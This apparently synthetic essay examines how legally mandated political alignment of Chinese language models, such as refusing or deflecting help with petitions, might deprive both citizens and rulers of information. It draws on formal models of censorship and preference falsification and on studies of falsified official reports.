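# Language models required to express official values, and what rulers and citizens lose sight of

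## The ruler's information problem and models that must speak for the state

Some governments require the makers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek, to keep the models' answers in line with official political values. China was among the first to do so. Political scientists have long argued that censorship hides what is happening in society from rulers as well as from the public, because people who fear punishment stop reporting what is wrong. Researchers have so far studied only parts of the newer question of whether rules for language models have the same effect.

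Suppose a county in China has taken farmland for development, and the families who worked it believe the county underpaid them. One villager asks a chatbot why the rest of the money has not come and how the families could petition for it together. A county official who has heard that the village is restless asks the assistant on the government network much the same question. Both tools run on the same model, and both people read that compensation follows the law and that citizens may raise concerns through official channels. The villager gets no help with a petition, and the official still does not know how many families are angry or whether they are right about the money.

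The scene is invented, but its parts have precedents. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked Kimi, a chatbot from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to help organise a lawful petition. Kimi gave a practical framework when the request named Canadian cities, but withheld that help and pointed to official channels when the same request named Chinese ones. Those petitions concerned government policies rather than a village's land, so we can only guess how Kimi would handle the farmland case.

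Under the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), departments that use models for question answering and document drafting should choose only ones filed with the internet regulator, and counties should in principle use the models of the government above them. Many offices had deployed models before the guidelines. Thome (2025), in *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments*, cites a Chinese think tank's count of 72 provincial and city governments that had deployed DeepSeek by early March 2025. A citizen and an official may therefore well use the same model, but the official's version may draw on local documents that the citizen's lacks.

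### Wintrobe's dilemma

The ruler's information problem is older than language models, and its standard statement is in Wintrobe's (1998) *The Dictator's Dilemma*. A dictator can command worship but cannot find out whether it is genuine. Wintrobe's example is the emperor Nero, who was prouder of his lyre playing than of anything else. The Greek cities sent him every prize they had for it, and he concluded that only the Greeks really listened to music. Wintrobe draws the paradox that rulers have more reason to feel insecure the more people fear them, because frightened people say less that might displease and the ruler therefore knows less.

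*Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) takes Nicolae Ceauşescu as its case. In late 1989 the Romanian leader spoke from a balcony in Bucharest to a crowd that party officials had assembled. The crowd jeered, and the video shows his shock. He was dead within four days of the speech.

The *dictator's information problem* is that a ruler who punishes unwelcome speech also loses the reports needed to know what people think and what is going wrong. Rulers know this. Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, describes their conflicting wishes to stop opponents from mobilising and to learn what citizens are quietly angry about. They try to satisfy both with petition systems and opinion polls that only officials may read.

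Does ignorance make a ruler weaker? Wintrobe thought so. Gehlbach and colleagues built a small formal model to check, and the answer is that it depends. Let *p* be the chance, before anyone has said anything, that the ruler is popular. A popular ruler always sees public support. An unpopular one sees it too with probability *q*, and *q* rises with repression, because frightened people state preferences they do not hold (*preference falsification*, in the economist Timur Kuran's term). After watching a cheering crowd, the ruler should believe in his own popularity with probability

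*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*).

If *p* is 0.4, cheering raises the estimate from 40 per cent to about 87 per cent in a mild regime, where *q* is 0.1, but only to about 43 per cent in a harsh one, where *q* is 0.9.

But repression also makes it easier to send out the security forces. In the model's harshest regimes, the ruler mobilises them whenever there might be a threat and survives, though mobilising is sometimes unnecessary. He is in danger at moderate levels of repression, and only if he was fairly unlikely to be popular to begin with. He then gambles that the cheers are real, while the opposition, which sees the same crowd and is also guessing, gambles that they are not.

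So a state can be badly informed and quite secure. Evidence that a language model hides opinion from officials would not by itself show that it endangers them. But the formal model is about popularity, and rulers need to know other things. A government with extensive policing may still not know, for example, where compensation money went.

### From training text to the chat window

Where could official values enter a language model? Developers build and serve one in four steps, and each step offers an opening.

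The first is *pretraining*, in which a program tries to predict the next fragment of a word across very large amounts of text. Each error leads to small changes in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up. The model mostly cannot supply what the text leaves out. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, note that decades of censorship have left Chinese digital text with little about protest and other collective action, while government positions appear in widely used training data. A model can absorb that slant even if no one at the company wanted it to.

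In the next stage, *post-training*, the developer teaches the model how to answer and what to decline, for instance by showing it good replies or rewarding the better of two. This too changes the weights, and further training can change them again. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reports that one DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps. A model that developers derived from it answered that the evidence showed internment-type facilities.

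*Filters* are separate programs that inspect a question before the model receives it, or an answer before the user does, and can block either. Liu and colleagues encountered such blocks on Alibaba's Qwen, where the platform returned an inspection error instead of a reply, and counted them as refusals. The last part is the *service* itself, the app, hotline or office assistant. Its operator can add standing instructions that users never see, attach documents for the model to consult, require a login and record what people type.

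From outside, it is often hard to tell which step produced a given answer. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of DeepSeek, lists training text, fine-tuning (a form of post-training) and later filtering as possible sources. The difference matters a good deal for the county official. Liu and colleagues point out that a restriction in the serving software affects only that provider's service, while a restriction in the weights is present in every copy of the model. An engineer could leave a filter out of an internal version, but would have to retrain the model to remove a restriction from its weights.

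There is little sign that ordinary offices are meant to get a more candid model. Under the Guidelines, departments that provide model services must comply with the Interim Measures, China's 2023 rules for generative AI, and must set up mechanisms to determine which queries the model should answer or refuse. Classified systems fall under separate secrecy requirements and could conceivably include a more candid model for senior leaders, but that is speculation.

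### What makes a model state-aligned

A *state-aligned model* is a language model that its developer has shaped to meet a legal duty to express official values or avoid forbidden political content. In China, the duty is to uphold "core socialist values". CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* reports that 611 generative AI services, along with 306 apps, had completed the mandatory registration by November 2025. Other states have shown the same interest but have less elaborate rules. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) lists reports of state intervention, or of attempts to build politically aligned models, in Vietnam, Thailand, Russia, Belarus and Iran.

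The legal duty distinguishes such a model from two similar kinds. A company may tilt its model toward its own agenda, a risk the same paper raises, or make it overly cautious to avoid trouble. A model may also pick up a government's line from its training text without anyone ordering it. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus, both American, gave more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English.

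A model's answers alone rarely show what caused them. Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models and found that the Chinese models refused far more often. The gap shrank on less sensitive topics, which general technical weakness would not explain. Switching between Chinese and English mattered less than where the developer was based, which suggests that training text is not the only cause. Pan and Xu infer that regulation probably contributes, but acknowledge that an observational comparison cannot prove it. Nor does a refusal to discuss China, by itself, show the effect of Chinese law. The American models that Liu and colleagues tested refused about 23 per cent of political requests set in China and none of the otherwise identical requests set in foreign democracies.

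A state-aligned model also doesn't have to refuse. It can *deflect*, withholding the help without openly declining, as with the advice to use official channels. It can also answer fluently and put the government's case. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, call this "state-aligned framing", meaning a response that advances the official narrative on its subject. They found that refusals fell and such framing rose across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models that can read images. A user who gets a refusal at least knows that something is missing. An American model can also produce state-aligned framing, but that doesn't make it a state-aligned model, because that term refers to models under the legal duty.

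The alignment is also incomplete and varies by language. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points about 26 per cent of the time in Chinese and 7 per cent in English.

### Whose knowledge suffers

"Loss of information" can mean three things here, and a regime minds only some of them. Citizens can lose information about the state, such as whether the county broke its own compensation rules or what happened in the last village that complained. They can lose information about one another, such as whether the neighbours are also angry and would sign. The state can lose information about citizens, including their anger and the facts behind it.

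The purpose of censorship is often to keep citizens from knowing what others think. Protest is risky when few people join, so people's willingness to act depends on what they expect others to do. In Farrell's account, regimes want to know what the public thinks without the public knowing it too. A model that refuses to help with a joint petition serves that aim. But the Chinese models in Liu and colleagues' study also refused 42 per cent of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone, and they argue that such refusals deprive rulers of criticism they could have learned from.

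That argument is an inference from the models' behaviour, since the study did not check what officials knew before or after. A grievance may also be recorded even if the model refuses to answer it, and the Guidelines require government departments to manage and regularly audit the logs of their own models. The villager can also call a complaint hotline. Chinese cities run these on the number 12345, and Beijing's took 40,000 to 50,000 calls a day in 2023, according to Soon Kueh's *Why Deepseek Appeasing Karens is Key to CCP Stability*. Complaints about potholes are welcome, but complaints that threaten powerful local officials carry more risk, and those officials have their own reasons to keep trouble quiet because their performance reviews count social stability. Since early 2025, some of these hotlines have used DeepSeek to help sort complaints, so a model can now process a complaint before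 it reaches the person who should read it.

If mandated alignment is to blind a state, then, a whole chain of steps has to hold:

1. The legal duty changes what models answer about grievances and failures, beyond what a cautious developer and censored training text would have produced anyway.
2. People rely on those answers enough for the change to matter. A villager who shrugs and calls the hotline has cost the state nothing.
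3. Candid information then drops out of what officials see. Either citizens stop voicing it, or they voice it and a model that sorts, summarises or drafts for officials loses it or softens it.
4. Officials take what remains at face value. One who knows that the assistant avoids land disputes can allow for its silence, which is harder when the assistant gives a smooth answer.
5. No *internal channel*, a route by which candid information reaches officials but not the public, makes up the difference. Restricted bulletins, secret polls and petitions are the usual ones, and the models' own logs might become another.
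6. The gap changes what the state does. A county that would have ignored the village in any case decides no differently for not having heard from it.

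## Why silencing people leaves the ruler guessing

A ruler facing Wintrobe's dilemma can't recover the missing knowledge simply by discounting the cheers of people known to be afraid. The reason is partly arithmetic and partly that citizens are often as badly informed about one another as the ruler is about them.

Kuran (1989) set out the citizens' side in *Sparks and prairie fires*. He began with revolutions in France, Russia and Iran that had surprised even people working to bring them about, and asked why events that seem inevitable afterwards are so hard to foresee. He distinguished a person's *private preference*, the position she would take in a secret ballot, from her *public preference*, the one she states where others can hear it. She loses some self-respect by pretending, and loses more as the gap between the two grows. But each side rewards its supporters and makes life hard for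 its opponents, and it can do more of both as its numbers grow.

Kuran assumes that people deciding what to say about the government weigh only their own gains and losses. He leaves out the hope of changing the regime, a motive that most theories of revolution rely on, because one voice among millions has almost no effect on whether the regime changes. Someone who loathes the government may therefore have good reason to praise it.

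In symbols, let *x*, between 0 and 1, be how strongly a person privately favours the opposition, and let *S* be the share of the public that she expects to side with it openly. She sides with it herself when

*F*(*S*) + *N*(*x*) > *f*(1 − *S*) + *N*(1 − *x*).

Here *F* and *f* are the rewards of being on the opposition's side and the government's, and *N* is the satisfaction of being honest. Kuran keeps these functions general, but in the simplest case, where each reward rises one for one with that side's share and *N*(*x*) is *x*, the condition simplifies to *S* > 1 − *x*. A person with *x* = 0.7 speaks out once she expects more than 30 per cent of the public to do so, and that 30 per cent is her *threshold*.

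Adding a punishment worth 0.4 for siding with the opposition raises her threshold to 50 per cent. The strongest opponent, with *x* = 1, would previously have spoken up if she expected anyone to join her, but now she waits until she expects 20 per cent to do so. Nobody wants to go first, so the country looks loyal to everyone in it.

### Two silent villages

Small differences between thresholds can have very large effects. *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (2012) traces this idea to the sociologist Mark Granovetter and the economist Thomas Schelling, whose models Kuran and others later used to explain the 1989 uprisings in Eastern Europe.

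Suppose two villages each have ten households with grievances about land. A household's threshold is the number of others that must already be complaining before it joins in. In the upper village the thresholds are 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. In the lower village they are 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. No household is willing to complain first, so both villages are quiet.

Then an official insults the first household in each village, and its threshold drops to zero. In the upper village, its complaint prompts the second household to complain, those two complaints prompt the third, and so on until all ten have joined. In the lower village, the first household complains alone, because every other household is waiting for at least two complaints. The villages differ only by one step in one household's threshold. A county official who visited the day before would have found both equally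 calm, and a third village where everyone was content would have looked the same.

Kuran proposes a measure of this hidden danger, which he calls revolutionary potential. He takes the shift in public support that a revolution would bring, subtracts the jump in expectations needed to set it off, and divides the result by the largest shift possible. In one of his examples, 80 per cent of the public would end up with the opposition if people came to expect more than 50 per cent to join it, so the potential is 0.3. In the next, the opposition has become better able to reward its supporters. Everyone would now join it if people expected just over 20 per cent to do so, and the potential is 0.8. In both examples the whole public openly supports the government, so an official counting open opponents would find none.

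In this theory, a cascade starts when people learn how many others have been pretending, or when speaking out becomes less risky. Anger alone isn't enough, and it can grow for years while everyone waits for someone else to go first. A ruler who lets people talk in order to learn what they think therefore risks setting off a cascade, because they also hear one another. Kuran quotes Alexis de Tocqueville, the historian of the French Revolution, on how dangerous it is for a bad government to begin reforming itself.

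A theory about preferences that people hide is difficult to test. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) describes computer experiments with simulated citizens, designed to test whether Kuran's account can explain why cascades are possible but rare. Researchers can use such experiments to check the theory's logic, but not to find out how many people in a real country are pretending.

### What a ruler can infer from silence

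Suppose the ruler understands all this. He thinks there is a 30% chance that discontent is high in one county, and he waits to see whether complaints arrive.

In an open setting, complaints appear with probability 0.9 if discontent is high and 0.1 if it is low. None arrive. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, gives the probability that discontent is high anyway:

(0.30 × 0.1) / (0.30 × 0.1 + 0.70 × 0.9) ≈ 0.05.

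The ruler can turn to other matters. Under repression, complaints appear with probability only 0.2 if discontent is high and 0.05 if it is low, and the same silence gives

(0.30 × 0.8) / (0.30 × 0.8 + 0.70 × 0.95) ≈ 0.27.

The ruler's estimate of the danger started at 0.30 and has hardly moved. Because he allows for fear, he doesn't take silence as proof of contentment, but he still can't tell which quiet counties are content. A ruler who forgot to allow for fear would read the silence as if it came from an open society and put the danger at 0.05, when it is nearly six times that.

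Under repression, a complaint still raises the ruler's estimate to about 0.63, compared with 0.79 in the open setting. But complaints now arrive less than 10 per cent of the time, so the ruler seldom has one to learn from.

*Mutual information* combines the two cases, complaint and silence, into one number. It measures how much, on average, observing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Uncertainty itself is measurable in bits: a fair coin toss carries one bit, and a question with chances *p* and 1 − *p* carries

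*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

For the county, with *p* = 0.30, that is about 0.88 bits. Write *D* for the level of discontent and *C* for whether complaints appear. The mutual information is

*I*(*D*; *C*) = *H*(*D*) − *H*(*D* | *C*),

where the last term is the average uncertainty left once the ruler knows whether anyone has complained. It comes to about 0.46 bits in the open setting and 0.04 under repression. Complaints and their absence settle roughly half of the ruler's uncertainty in the first case and about 4 per cent in the second.

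Whether the lost information matters depends on what the ruler would do with it. Suppose he loses 1 unit by inspecting a county and 5 by leaving a seriously discontented one alone. He should then inspect whenever the probability of high discontent is above 0.2. In the open setting he inspects only when complaints arrive, and his average loss is 0.49, including the few cases he misses. Under repression even a silent county has a 0.27 probability of high discontent, so he inspects every county, as he would with no information, and his average loss is 1.

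The harshest regimes in the model by Gehlbach and colleagues behave the same way. Slantchev and Matush (2016) reach a related conclusion in another model, where rulers who don't know what citizens want have to repress indiscriminately.

A ruler who commissions a poll may not learn what citizens think. Kuran points out that ordinary citizens have little reason to survey their neighbours, because polls are expensive and most of the benefit would go to other people. A government can afford polls, but Gehlbach and colleagues assume that rulers in a repressive setting distrust them, and even distrust private conversations with old acquaintances, because the people answering may still be censoring themselves.

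### Officials who report on themselves

Information is also lost after people complain, because complaints pass through a township, a county and perhaps two more levels before they reach the ruler. Superiors use reports both to learn what is happening and to judge the people who send them, so a township head who reports an angry village is also reporting his own failure. Without lying, he can leave out one case, choose a milder word or wait until his review is over. The county head has the same reason to trim what he passes on, because the townships' troubles count against him.

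Officials can keep most complaints from the ruler even if each withholds only a modest share. If four officials stand between the public and the ruler in the open setting, and each passes on a complaint with probability 0.7, only about 24 per cent of complaints reach him. He then hears of trouble with probability 0.22 if discontent is high and 0.02 if it is low, and silence lowers his estimate of the probability that discontent is high only from 0.30 to 0.26. The mutual information falls from 0.46 bits to 0.07. Although citizens speak freely, their ruler knows little more than one who frightens them. If they are frightened as well, silence lowers his estimate only from 0.30 to 0.29.

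The example generously assumes that officials withhold complaints but don't invent good news. It also assumes that they decide independently, but in a real hierarchy, one instruction from above to make the figures look good could affect every level at once.

Officials further up the chain cannot recover what is missing from a report by studying it more carefully. If the prefecture has only the county's report, it needs a second source to learn what the county left out.

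Outsiders can see the effect of officials' incentives on economic statistics by checking them against other data. *Juking the Stats* compares the growth figures of Chinese provinces with their electricity data, which attract much less attention. The gap between the two widens in years when the leadership changes, as one would expect if officials adjust growth figures when their careers most depend on them. This evidence is indirect, because the industries that use the most electricity might also grow at a different pace in those years.

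Nian (2023), in *Curbing Bureaucratic Information Manipulation*, studied what happens when the central government gets a second source of information. In 2009, a reform began using survey teams already present in 40 per cent of Chinese counties to detect false figures. Nian compared counties with and without teams from 2005 to 2018, using growth in night-time light seen by satellite to estimate real growth. Exaggeration in the counties with teams fell by an amount equal to 5 per cent of their reported growth. A comparison based on the random placement of earlier rural teams in the 1980s gave similar results, which makes it less likely that other differences between the counties explain the fall.

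Rulers can also get information through personal connections. Jiang and Wallace (2017), in *Informal Institutions and Authoritarian Information Systems*, argue that authoritarian leaders have both formal and informal channels inside the hierarchy, and that one can substitute for the other. They too look for falsified growth, using machine learning to estimate a plausible figure and subtracting it from the reported one.

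These studies concern output, which leaves physical traces, such as factory lights that a satellite can photograph. No comparable instrument detects resentment over a land deal. The theory gives good reason to expect that officials also slant reports of grievances, though those reports would be harder to check.

### How much to censor

A ruler with unreliable officials might want journalists to watch them. *Media Freedom, Bureaucratic Incentives, and the Resource Curse*, by Egorov, Guriev and Sonin, compares two sources of information he could use. A secret service answers only to him, but it can make a deal with the bureaucrats it is supposed to watch, and preventing such deals is costly. Free media collect information from many places and so keep bureaucrats in check, but citizens read the same news and may use it to act together against him.

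How much media freedom a ruler allows depends on how much he needs a competent bureaucracy. A ruler whose revenue comes from oil has less reason to motivate his officials, so the model predicts less media freedom in resource-rich countries. Egorov, Guriev and Sonin find this pattern both across countries and over time. The result suggests that some rulers can do without the information free media would give them.

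Lorentzen (2009) points out in *Deliberately Incomplete Press Censorship* that the media in that model are either free or not. In his own model, the ruler can choose any amount of freedom in between. The ruler sets a limit on how much bad news newspapers may print, and a punishment for officials whose communities appear in it. Some officials then have a chance to take bribes, and taking them makes hardship in their communities more likely. Journalists report the hardship until they reach the limit. Communities read the news, count the grievances and decide whether to revolt, knowing that a revolt is more likely to succeed if more of them join.

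In a simple version, the country can be in one of three states. A revolt's chance of success equals the share of communities that join, and an aggrieved community joins if it believes that chance is above 50 per cent. The government stops the newspapers once they have reported grievances in 40 per cent of communities.

| Communities with a grievance | How likely this is | What the newspapers report | Revolt if the press is free? | Revolt with the limit? |
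|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5 | 20% | No | No |
| 40% | 0.4 | 40% | No | No |
| 70% | 0.1 | 40% | Yes | No |

When people read that 40 per cent of communities are suffering, they can't tell whether that is the full total or just the point where reporting stopped. An aggrieved community takes its own trouble as a sign that things are bad, and puts the probability of the worst state at about 30 per cent. A revolt would then have about a 49 per cent chance of success, so the community doesn't revolt. The government has kept the peace and still received accurate news half the time.

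But the government reads the same newspapers as its citizens. Lorentzen states that a government that censors is also unaware of the true level of discontent, and cannot identify all the officials whose communities are doing badly. The reports it reads are exact only in good times. In the example, when the reported figure is 40 per cent, there is a one in five chance that the real figure is 70.

The problem gets worse as the country becomes more volatile. If the chances of the three states are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, an aggrieved community that reads a figure of 40 per cent in the newspapers estimates a 56 per cent chance of success and revolts. The government has to lower the limit to 20 per cent to prevent this. Newspapers then report the same figure in every state, so nobody, including the government, learns anything from the total. The government may still keep them open because they expose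 some individual officials.

Lorentzen finds that partial freedom is the best policy when corruption does the government serious harm, when it has few other ways to catch dishonest officials, and when a revolt is a real danger and would be very damaging. More reporting also lets the government keep officials honest with weaker threats, because they will probably be exposed. If the government doesn't much mind corruption, it can censor heavily.

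If people already expect discontent to be so widespread that they would revolt even without any news, honest reporting might help the government, because the news would sometimes be reassuring. But if the government doesn't use the reports to discipline officials, people have no reason to believe that it would allow bad news to be published, so it ends up with a blackout that hurts it.

All of this assumes that journalists stick to local failings. Open criticism of national leaders would tell readers directly about the state of the whole country, so the limit would no longer keep them uncertain. The published version, *China's Strategic Censorship* (Lorentzen 2014), describes a regime that adjusts the amount of reporting according to underlying social tensions. This is harder for censors than applying a fixed rule, because they need to notice when tensions are rising.

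Chen and Xu (2015) start from a different problem, a government that people do not believe. It can make its present policy look more popular than it is, or it can please people directly with a reform it would rather not make. Suppose the policy is popular with probability 0.4. If the government announces that it is popular no matter what, citizens' belief stays at 0.4. If the government instead reforms half of the unpopular policies and claims popularity only for the policies it keeps, the same announcement raises their belief to about 0.57. A government that can make concessions has less reason to mislead people and is more credible when it reports good news.

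In this account, citizens lose information about one another. The government can exaggerate its support because it has something to conceal. So the model explains how reform and selective disclosure can coexist, as they do in China, but it doesn't show that the government has deprived itself of information. To show that, one would need to add Kuran's frightened citizens or the township head with his review coming up.

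### When more control brings more knowledge

These models don't establish that tightening control always leaves a ruler knowing less. Gehlbach and colleagues assume this, and remark that many scholars would treat it as axiomatic.

The assumption can fail, because the effect depends on whose complaints disappear. In the open setting, complaints appear with probability 0.9 under high discontent and 0.1 under low. If the government introduces a tedious form, people with trivial complaints might give up, so that the 0.1 falls to zero while the 0.9 falls only to 0.8. Complaints would then appear 24 per cent of the time instead of 34. But mutual information would rise from 0.46 bits to 0.58, because complaints would now appear only when discontent is high.

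Suppose instead that the government frightens only people with serious grievances, so that their probability of complaining falls from 0.9 to 0.5 while everyone else's stays at 0.1. Complaints then appear 22 per cent of the time, almost as often as with the form, but mutual information drops to 0.13 bits. An official who tracked only the number of complaints would hardly notice a difference between the two policies.

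The same distinction applies to rules for language models. If people relied on a chatbot that helped them report potholes but deflected questions about land, the state would mostly lose the complaints worth hearing. A chatbot that helped with every individual grievance and refused only to organise a crowd might deprive the state of very little knowledge. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models refused plain criticism, so those models do not closely resemble the second kind.

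In an earlier version of their paper, Gehlbach and colleagues let the ruler adjust punishment to produce any level of self-censorship he liked, and the dilemma disappeared. A real police force seems unlikely to have such fine control, as does a company guessing at what a regulator will tolerate. People also respond to what they fear might happen, which a ruler can't set precisely.

Elections are a cruder instrument, but they can also work in the ruler's favour. Suppose the opposition thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that he is popular, and will challenge him unless it is at least 70 per cent sure that he is. If an unpopular ruler always steals the election, a victory is no evidence of popularity. If he steals it no more than about 29 per cent of the time, a victory is convincing enough to deter a challenge. An unpopular ruler therefore has to accept some honest defeats for victories to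 be convincing. Gehlbach and colleagues call this the controlled revelation of discontent and conclude that it can allow for more repression, so better information may come with harsher rule.

The newspapers Lorentzen studied are another exception. A ruler who can stop them from publishing in a crisis can risk letting them publish the rest of the time, while one who had to choose between a completely free press and a silent one might well choose silence. Controlling officials is also different from controlling the public. The survey teams Nian studied increased the central government's control over the counties, which gave it better figures.

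Rulers with the most complete control may be the least likely to seek such information. In *The Authoritarian Wager* (Slantchev and Matush, 2019), rulers who can suppress all political action create despotic regimes, while those with more moderate means sometimes allow open contestation and accept the risk.

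## How misinformed past regimes were, and how they looked for the truth

China's Great Famine of 1959 to 1961 killed tens of millions of people, and false reports from officials helped to cause it. During the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign to transform the economy within a few years, local leaders greatly exaggerated their harvests, and the state took grain based on their reports. Suppose the state takes 30 per cent of the reported harvest. A commune that harvests 100 tonnes and reports it accurately keeps 70 for food and seed. If its leaders report 160 tonnes instead, the state takes 48 and the commune keeps 52. Leaders who had reported record harvests also had reason to hide the hunger that followed.

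*Concealing Corruption* (Pan and Chen, 2018) cites a 2011 study by James Kung and Shuo Chen, who found that provincial leaders with more to gain from promotion were more likely to falsify grain procurement figures, and that more people died as a result. Kung and Chen inferred ambition from party rank, since alternate members of the Central Committee could still hope for full membership, already a senior position for a provincial leader. Ambitious leaders probably carried out Mao's other policies more zealously too, so the false figures may not account for all the extra deaths.

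Modern growth figures are exaggerated in a similar way. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, Martinez (2022) applies the satellite method that Nian used on Chinese counties to whole countries. He estimated how much a country's reported GDP rises when its night-time light rises by 1 per cent. The same increase in light goes with a larger increase in reported GDP in autocracies, even after allowing for many other differences between countries. If every government reported honestly, and light followed the economy in the same way everywhere, the type of regime would make no difference. Martinez concludes that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 per cent. At that rate, an economy that grows by 4 per cent a year would be reported as growing by 5.4 per cent. After ten years it would be 48 per cent larger, but the official figures would put the increase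 at 69 per cent.

The exaggeration is worst where one would expect dishonesty, which suggests that economies under autocrats don't simply use light differently. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (Martinez, 2017), an earlier version of the paper, found a larger gap in years of low growth, before elections, and after a country stopped qualifying for foreign aid and so no longer gained by looking poor. In an interview, Harris School of Public Policy's *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance*, Martinez adds that autocracies inflate public investment and government consumption, which outsiders can't check, but not trade figures, which they can.

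These are published figures, though, and a ruler may have better ones. The Becker Friedman Institute's research summary *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* notes that the Soviet Union executed the officials in charge of its 1937 census because the results were unsatisfactory. This gave their successors a strong reason not to report bad news to the top. The same summary mentions that Li Keqiang, later China's premier, allegedly admitted that the country's GDP figures were unreliable, but knowing this does not give a leader the correct figures.

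### Complaints that stopped at the prefecture

Outsiders can rarely compare what local officials knew with what they told their superiors. Pan and Chen could, because in December 2014 someone leaked the emails of a propaganda department in south central China. The department served a prefecture, which ranks between a county and a province. Pan and Chen call it J. Prefecture. One of the department's jobs was to collect online complaints that were making people angry and report them to the province. From January to November 2014 it collected 1,412 distinct complaints. It sent 590 to the province and circulated the rest only within the prefecture.

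| Whom the complaint accused | Collected | Sent to the province | Share sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prefecture government | 78 | 17 | 22% |
| Counties with ties to prefecture leaders | 187 | 71 | 38% |
| Other counties | 136 | 68 | 50% |
| All complaints, including those that alleged no wrongdoing | 1,412 | 590 | 42% |

A county had ties if at least two members of the prefecture's top party committee came from it or had worked there. The department sometimes treated similarly serious accusations differently. It told the province about police in one county who had allegedly tortured suspects, but not about city officers in another who had allegedly beaten people for amusement outside a meeting on social stability.

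Accusations against the prefecture made up 5.5 per cent of the complaints that the department collected, but only 2.9 per cent of those that the province received. The complaints that reached the province were also milder in general. With other features held constant, complaints about a group's grievance were 46 percentage points less likely to be passed up than those about a single person's or household's. The most positively worded complaints were 51 points more likely to be passed up than the most negative. A village's complaint that the county had underpaid it for its land would have been less likely to be passed up, both because the grievance was shared and because the wording would have been negative.

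Pan and Chen found little sign that the department made anything up, and its superiors would have had trouble punishing it for what it left out. The department was supposed to report misconduct by the prefecture's party leaders, who also controlled the promotion of its head.

Citizens had posted 84 per cent of the complaints on websites where the prefecture could not delete anything, so provincial officials could have found most of them by searching. Pan and Chen infer that these officials weren't looking. But the two researchers could not observe phone calls or conversations, through which the officials may have learned of some complaints. The case covers only one prefecture, although 45 of the 54 others that Pan and Chen sampled had the same pattern of career incentives, with prefecture leaders still seeking promotion and provincial leaders who no longer were.

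### East Germany in 1989

A ruler who distrusts local officials can use informers to bypass them. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had well over 100,000 informers in a country of about 16 million people. In the autumn of 1989 crowds filled the streets anyway, the Berlin Wall opened on 9 November, and the state disappeared within a year. Farrell cites East Germany as a regime that fell unexpectedly because its citizens had been quietly angry.

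In CACR's *Martin K. Dimitrov on China's Regime Resilience in Comparative Perspective* (2023), the political scientist Martin Dimitrov argues that the communist regimes of Eastern Europe had plenty of information but couldn't act on it. He spent 15 years in several dozen archives, reading what officials in communist Europe and China wrote for one another, and interviewed almost 100 people. The East European welfare states had raised expectations that their economies could no longer meet. After the killings around Tiananmen Square in June 1989, insiders in several countries considered whether force would keep them in power too, but judged that people were no longer frightened enough for it to work.

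Farrell and Dimitrov may both be right. An informer can report that a neighbour hates the government, but, as in Kuran's theory, whether the neighbour marches depends on how many others he expects to join him. A secret police force could therefore describe the public mood accurately and still fail to predict when people would act on it.

### Asking in private

Communist governments also tried gentler methods than using informants. State journalists wrote restricted bulletins for officials, containing news they could not publish. Dimitrov's archives are full of such documents, whose writers expected only the intended readers to see them.

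Governments also commissioned secret polls, with mixed results. A former employee of a Bulgarian polling centre told Dimitrov about surveys in which 90 to 92 per cent of people agreed with official policy. The pollsters told the leadership that this couldn't be true, "and they knew it". Insiders learned to look at the share who dared to object rather than the share who approved. Polls in Eastern Europe became more accurate in the 1980s as people became less afraid, so these governments got their best polling when their hold on the public was weakening. Dimitrov is sceptical of polls in which 95 per cent of Chinese people approve of the central government. He trusts answers about local government more, where declared support has gradually fallen, but adds that nobody knows how many people are still pretending.

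Complaints had an advantage over polls because people volunteered them in the hope of getting something. Most concerned jobs, housing or, in China, the loss of land, and only a few attacked the party. Officials who tallied the letters could see trends, although the people who complained were not a random sample. Officials also believed that citizens whose material needs were met were less likely to turn to political opposition.

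Officials therefore worried when complaints became rare. One regional administrator in Bulgaria remarked that either the government had solved everyone's problems or people no longer trusted it. Letters to the authorities are private, so officials can settle a complaint before others hear of it. People who have given up on letters may protest instead, and others may join them. According to Dimitrov, complaints fell in both China and Eastern Europe before the upheavals of 1989. But a fall could also mean that life had improved, so officials needed other signs of the public mood to interpret it.

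CommBox's abstract of Dimitrov's book *Dictatorship and Information* (2023) distinguishes methods that assess open discontent after it occurs from more sophisticated channels that anticipate it. Counting protests is a method of the first kind. Complaints can give earlier warning, but only while people are still willing to make them.

### Criticism without crowds

A government can learn about citizens' complaints from social media without running a complaints office, if it is willing to leave them where others can read them. The Chinese government seems to have found a compromise in the early 2010s, which King, Pan and Roberts (2013) describe in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*. They built a system that downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites before censors could read them, and later checked which had been removed. Censors removed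 about 13 per cent of the more than 11 million posts collected.

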